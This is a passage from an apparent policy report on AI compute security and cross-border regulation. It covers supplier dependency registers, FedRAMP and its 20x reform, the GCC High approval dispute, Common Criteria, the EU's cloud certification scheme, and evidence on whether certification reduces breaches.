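Operators treat their customer lists and spare capacity as commercial secrets, and developers may not want rivals to know where they host their models. European authorities can demand information from a supplier once they designate it as critical. Before that, they depend largely on what its customers report, and those customers may not know enough to show that the supplier is critical. The FSB's members also found it difficult to monitor AI suppliers outside financial regulation.

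Regulators could send a short, confidential questionnaire to every supplier above a certain size, whether designated or not. Suppliers could be asked which regions they use and which single failures would stop their service, but not for prices or technical designs. Regulators would need legal authority in each country to require answers, since a company with something to hide would be the least likely to answer voluntarily.

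Even honest suppliers will not know all the subcontractors they rely on. The FSB calls this one of the hardest areas to assess, because AI supply chains are complex and financial firms have little ability to monitor AI companies. Regulators also have to decide how far down the supply chain a register should go. Nearly every AI service depends on one of a few chipmakers, so a register that followed every chain to its end would link almost every service to the others.

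A practical rule would be for the register to list only dependencies whose failure could interrupt the service before the customer had time to respond. The register could leave out a chipmaker's deliveries, because a hospital's existing machines would not halt that day if deliveries stopped. It should include the source of the chipmaker's firmware, because faulty firmware could halt those machines within minutes.

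Regulators can estimate how many dependent services they have missed by comparing two lists. Suppose customers' reports identify 12 services that depend on a region, the operator's records identify 15, and ten appear on both. The operator's list includes ten of the customers' 12, or five-sixths. If it includes the same share of all dependent services, the total is 15 ÷ (5/6), or 18. Together the lists contain 17 different services, so about one is missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both lists tend to miss the same services, which is likely for services that depend on the region through several subcontractors.

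### The power to act on the data

Knowing that 21 services depend on one region does not make them safer. UK regulators knew about the concentration in cloud services for years before the Treasury designated any supplier as critical. The EU's overseers can investigate a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. They can fine it for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, which would be hard to do if the banks had no alternative supplier.

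The largest suppliers are also mostly American. DORA lets financial firms keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier has a subsidiary there, which gives the authorities a company to deal with. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary in Ireland may be unable to change a system that engineers in the United States designed and run.

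Regulators usually have more power over an operator's customers than over the operator. A bank supervisor who found that seven of ten critical services depended on one region could require the banks to test a fallback, without any new authority over the operator. A hospital regulator might lack that power, or the money to pay for a second supplier. Pooled data would at least show the government where those gaps were most dangerous.

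Some decisions belong to no single regulator. If 21 services needed to move and the fallback region had room for six, someone would have to choose among payments, patient care and electricity. The three regulators could agree on an order in advance, but it would work only if the operator followed it, and the operator's contracts might promise the space to customers who had paid to reserve it.

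## What earlier attempts at common security rules achieved

Governments have shared security assessments for more than 25 years. These schemes have spared companies and agencies some repeated work, but there is no strong evidence that they prevent breaches. Their longest delays came from overloaded reviewers and from disputes over foreign suppliers.

### FedRAMP's first 13 years

Before FedRAMP began in 2011, each US federal agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. FedRAMP's principle was "do once, use many times". A provider applies a standard set of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems and hires an accredited firm to test them. One agency usually sponsors the provider and reviews the results. Other agencies can then reuse those results, though each still decides for itself whether to use the service.

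GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) has the best figures on uptake. By April 2023 FedRAMP had authorised 300 services, and 24 large agencies had used those authorisations 1,478 times, up from 926 in July 2019. On average, therefore, about five agencies used each service, so one assessment may have replaced up to four others. The saving was probably smaller, because some agencies would not have bought a service they had to assess themselves.

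It is unclear whether FedRAMP saved money. Eight providers estimated spending between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, but they counted different things. One reported $367,000 for its assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million, including staff and new infrastructure. Sponsoring an authorisation usually cost an agency between $69,000 and $400,000. GAO concluded that without consistent data the government could not tell whether it was meeting its goal of lower costs. Nine agencies also admitted using services without the required FedRAMP authorisation.

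The programme was also slow. By its own account, FedRAMP (2025) had completed just over 350 services in 13 years, or about 27 a year. Final decisions took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting in late 2024, when the plan for the year was to complete 50. The central team was small, many agencies lacked the resources to sponsor a provider, and a joint board that offered another route closed before a replacement existed.

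Providers had also built separate government versions of their services in response to the requirements, and FedRAMP describes these as lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial ones. An AI operator that did the same would have to reserve accelerators for government work, even when other customers needed them.

### The 20x reform

FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in the year to September 2025, more than five times its earlier average. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, estimated that an authorisation now took about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

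Part of the increase came from clearing the queue. The final review also became faster, partly because FedRAMP narrowed it. Reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and instead checked that agencies had enough information to judge the risk themselves.

A more fundamental reform, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025. Providers show that they achieve security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, using automated checks instead of long written descriptions, and they no longer need an agency sponsor. According to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, the first pilot initially approved 12 of 26 submissions for low-impact services, and the second approved 8 of 14 for moderate-impact services.

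The pilots found that providers could build the checks into their existing tools, but FedRAMP reports that assessors were unsure how deeply to test. Two assessors could therefore approve the same indicator after very different amounts of work. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* notes that no participant in the first pilot was interested in reusing existing assessments such as SOC 2 reports. This is surprising because the programme was meant to reduce repeated work, and it suggests that old reports may be a poor fit for a scheme designed to use automated evidence.

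FedRAMP opened its faster route, 20x, to the public in the summer of 2026. By early November one product, from the AI company Perplexity, had a full "Class C" certificate, which roughly corresponds to the old moderate level. Seven had a new entry-level certificate, and nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). No product had a 20x certificate at the highest level. FedRAMP had planned to open a pilot for large cloud infrastructure at that level by September 2026, but in October it was still consulting on the requirements. The operators that matter most for AI compute will therefore be among the last to use 20x.

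FedRAMP's website listed 557 certified services in 2026, 37 of them under 20x. In July, FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse a certificate, so future uptake will be harder to measure from outside.

A common programme can also help in an emergency. In July 2026 FedRAMP emailed the security contacts of its certified services to test whether they would respond. According to FedRAMP, 652 services (99%) had responded after several reminders, and the other ten now face losing their certificates. If researchers found a serious flaw in accelerator firmware, one office could warn hundreds of providers at once. Since November, each product's public listing has shown which outside services it relies on and how it uses them. Financial regulators have struggled to collect similar information on indirect dependence, although these listings cover only products offered to the federal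 government.

FedRAMP has not ended duplication even within the United States. State and local governments have a similar scheme, run by GovRAMP, which said in its plans for 2026 that it was still seeking a fast track to federal recognition.

### An approval that reviewers doubted

A shared approval can become hard to refuse, as happened with GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department adopted it in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions over three years without getting what they needed, according to *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026).

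FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and restarted it the next year with a new team. That team reviewed only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product with conditions in December 2024 because refusing would have affected the agencies that already used it. By then, many defence contractors used it too.

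Microsoft had hired and paid the firms that assessed the product. A former reviewer told Dudley and Burke that two of these firms had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. The firm that completed the assessment denies it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Microsoft says it has met FedRAMP's conditions. The account relies partly on unnamed officials and covers only one product, but internal documents support its main points.

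If Germany had accepted FedRAMP certificates, it would have accepted this one, perhaps without seeing the cover report that listed the unknown risks. It might also not have known that Microsoft was using engineers in China to maintain the Justice Department's cloud systems. Department officials were surprised to learn this from journalists in 2025. Microsoft has since ended the practice, and says it had told the department about its foreign engineers before 2020.

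Approval did not stop determined attackers either. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into a cheaper version of the service, which FedRAMP had authorised, and stole emails from senior officials. Agencies do not always monitor services after approval. In June 2026 GAO recommended that the State Department and two other agencies fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

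### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria arrangement lets a manufacturer sell a product, such as a firewall or smart card, in several countries after a single evaluation. A laboratory tests the product against a written description of its security, and a national authority then issues a certificate that the other members accept. The arrangement began in 1998 and now has more than 30 member countries.

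Seven assurance levels describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Members once recognised one another's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they agreed to lower the general limit to level 2, because evaluations at higher levels were slow and laboratories did not always reach comparable results. They still recognise certificates up to level 4 if international experts have agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. Recognition has gone furthest among a smaller group of European countries that trust one another and accepted one another's certificates at the highest levels for a narrow type of product, smart cards.

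A higher certification level does not guarantee a secure product. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, and the next year the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in the operating system. A certificate also applies only to a particular version of a product, used under stated conditions.

Common Criteria could suit some parts of an AI data centre, such as a management controller or a network card. A regulator could not use it to judge whether the operator had connected those parts safely, and the certificate might no longer cover a product after a major firmware update.

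### The EU's delayed cloud certificate

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for voluntary certificates that every member state would recognise. The EU has completed only one scheme since then, a version of Common Criteria adopted in 2024. Schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity stalled because of procedural complexity, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*.

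Governments also disagreed about whether the cloud scheme, known as EUCS, should cover only technical risks or strategic ones too, as Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) explains. An American company with a well-guarded data centre in Frankfurt could meet every technical requirement, but a US court might still order the parent company to hand over data. France wanted the highest certificate to exclude providers exposed to such orders, while the Netherlands and several other countries worried about losing access to American services. Because both sides agreed on the facts, more testing could not settle their disagreement about how much the legal risk mattered.

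In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act under which certification would rely on technical criteria and leave out sovereignty requirements, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission says in *Cybersecurity package questions answers* that work on EUCS "will resume", and that other parts of the revised Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act will deal with sovereignty.

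ENISA would have one year to draft a scheme after a Commission request. According to TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers*, a company could also get a certificate for its overall security, which could create a presumption that it complies with NIS2. An operator could then use the same certificate in every member state, even though the national versions of NIS2 differ.

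The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and member states. Parliament's research service found a strong case for reform but gaps in the Commission's analysis of the proposal's effects, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*. The final draft of EUCS was still pending in February, more than five years after ENISA's first public draft.

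Separating technical security from sovereignty should help experts finish the technical scheme, but it may only move the dispute to procurement. If a French ministry bought cloud services only at the highest sovereignty level, an American operator could hold the best technical certificate and still lose the contract. The ministry would, however, have to give sovereignty as its reason for rejecting the operator.

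### The planned EU-US agreement

In early 2026 the OECD reported no progress beyond the 2025 commitment to negotiate mutual recognition. A cloud agreement would also be hard to write now, because the EU has no finished cloud certificate for the US to recognise and FedRAMP is replacing most of its own process.

An earlier transatlantic agreement suggests how long this could take. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part of the agreement did not work in practice until they revised it in 2017. The US regulator then assessed each member state's inspectorate, finishing in 2019. The agreement succeeded once each side had checked how the other's inspectors worked, and it did not require identical laws.

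Negotiators could take the same approach to AI compute by starting with one type of test, such as whether management controllers reject altered firmware. But a report on a data centre's weak points would help a spy far more than a report on how a factory keeps its medicines sterile.

### Whether certificates reduce breaches

The UK government says that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, a basic national certificate, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, and they might have had fewer breaches even without it.

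Certification can also attract less trustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, so it attracted companies that needed to look better than they were. The study covered consumer websites, and a demanding assessment should be harder to abuse.

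Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied US healthcare organisations in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*. Those that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when regulation had prompted the investment. Perhaps organisations that invested voluntarily chose the measures they most needed, while those responding to regulation bought what the rules listed.

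Better evidence comes from laws that took effect at different times in different places. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares US states before and after they required companies to disclose breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. Because the study follows the same states over time, differences between careful and careless companies are less likely to explain the result. However, the study measures the effect of disclosure, not certification.

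None of these studies covers AI data centres or attacks by foreign intelligence services. The evidence shows that some security rules can reduce harm, but it is too weak to estimate how many breaches a shared certificate would prevent. A common record of test results and incidents would allow better research. For example, if 200 data centres reported both in the same format, researchers could check whether those that passed the firmware test had fewer intrusions.

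### The case against a single rulebook

The study of disclosure laws also supports one of the best arguments against harmonisation. The study was possible only because states had acted separately. California's disclosure law took effect in 2003, and the other states copied it over the next 15 years. If Congress had insisted on one national rule from the start, California might have had to wait, and researchers would have had no states without a law to compare with California. Separate rules also limit the damage a bad rule can do.

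However, governments learn from such experiments only if they can compare the results. For example, one country might require data centres to restore hospital services within four hours, while another allows 24. If both measured the time the same way, other governments could compare the costs and harm under each rule.

Critics also fear that countries will agree only on what the least demanding member accepts. The Common Criteria members did lower their general limit for mutual recognition from level 4 to level 2. But a country can treat the common standard as a minimum and add requirements, as NIS2 allows. The risk is greater under mutual recognition, because a strict country may have to accept a certificate from a careless laboratory abroad. Such a country needs the right to check foreign laboratories and to suspend recognition if their work is poor.

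Uniform rules can also spread a single flaw. In 2017 researchers found that a widely used family of Infineon security chips generated encryption keys that attackers could work out. The chips held high-level Common Criteria certificates, but the evaluators had missed the problem. Estonia had used the chips in about 750,000 identity cards and had to suspend the cards' digital certificates until their owners updated them.

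Such failures can also occur without harmonisation, because companies often choose the same popular product when no rule requires it, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Regulators can reduce the danger by specifying the required result and letting operators choose the design. For example, two operators could both meet a requirement to reject altered firmware while using chips from different manufacturers. A common test can still miss the same flaw at every operator, so each regulator should be free to add its own tests and share its findings.

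Large companies may also write the rules to suit themselves. They can afford to send staff to every standards meeting, and governments depend on their expertise. People move between government and industry, too. In 2025 Microsoft hired the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High. The company told Dudley and Burke that there was "absolutely no connection" between the two events, but even an unrelated hire can make other countries doubt an approval.

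Keeping the rules separate would not solve this, because fragmentation also favours large companies. The regulator could offer better protection by choosing the assessor and collecting the fee from the operator. An assessor that the operator cannot drop would have less reason to keep its doubts private, although the General Services Administration maintains that paying assessors directly creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors.

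The objection about rival states has no complete answer. The United States would not let Chinese inspectors examine the defences around an American developer's weights, and China already requires its own licensed assessors. Each country would also have reason to doubt a favourable report the other wrote about its own data centres.

Rivals could still share definitions and a little evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be being used for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This could help check compliance with an agreement on large training runs, though it would not show whether model weights were protected from theft.

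### Common evidence with national thresholds

Most of these objections are weaker against a framework that standardises definitions and tests but lets each country set its own pass mark. The table shows how this could work for AI compute.

| Subject | What countries define or measure in the same way | What each country decides |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Hours until full service returns in a live test | The longest acceptable interruption for each type of service |
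| Firmware | Number of controllers tested, and number that accept altered software | How many to test, and how soon to fix failures |
| Stolen weights | A definition that includes copying without any interruption | Which models it covers, and the deadline for reports |
| Foreign control | Each owner's share and home country | Which owners to exclude |

An operator would save less than under identical rules, because it would still have to meet the strictest threshold or offer different services in different countries. Governments could also use thresholds to protect local companies. A limit on foreign ownership, for example, might serve a security purpose or might only keep out a competitor. Common evidence would show how countries' thresholds differ, but it would not settle which purpose a limit served.

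### What carries over to AI compute

FedRAMP's queue may be a poor guide to how long it would take to assess the largest AI operators. Belfield argues that governance of the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten of the biggest companies, whereas FedRAMP deals with hundreds of services. If a regulator spent 2,000 hours a year on each of ten operators, it would need about 12 full-time experts. A government could afford that many but may have difficulty finding them. In 2025 FedRAMP had nearly ten unfilled positions and named hiring and retaining qualified staff as its biggest risk.

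This advantage applies mainly to the most advanced models. A regulator concerned with hospitals and banks would also have to examine many smaller operators, including some that train no models. The old problems of queues and paperwork could return for these smaller operators.

It is also harder for a regulator to refuse an operator when there are few others. FedRAMP felt unable to reject a product that several agencies already used, and a regulator would have even less freedom if 21 critical services depended on a single cloud region. The regulator should therefore complete the main tests before services come to depend on an operator. For a new site, it could limit the number of critical services until the operator had passed.

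Governments may be able to offer countries a stronger incentive to join than earlier schemes did. Belfield proposes that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if they join a common inspection system. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore enforce the condition. His argument assumes that the most advanced models will keep needing huge amounts of compute, and he recognises that it would be much weaker if training became more efficient or easier to spread across many sites.

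The biggest difference from earlier schemes is that the attackers include states. The Common Criteria level that members generally recognise tests only whether a product resists attackers with basic abilities. An AI developer's weights may need protection from an intelligence agency, and Belfield noted in 2024 that no company yet reached even SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Allies could reasonably accept one another's tests of backups, access controls and firmware signatures. But each government will probably want its own inspectors for data centres that have to withstand foreign intelligence services, even if an ally has already run the same tests.
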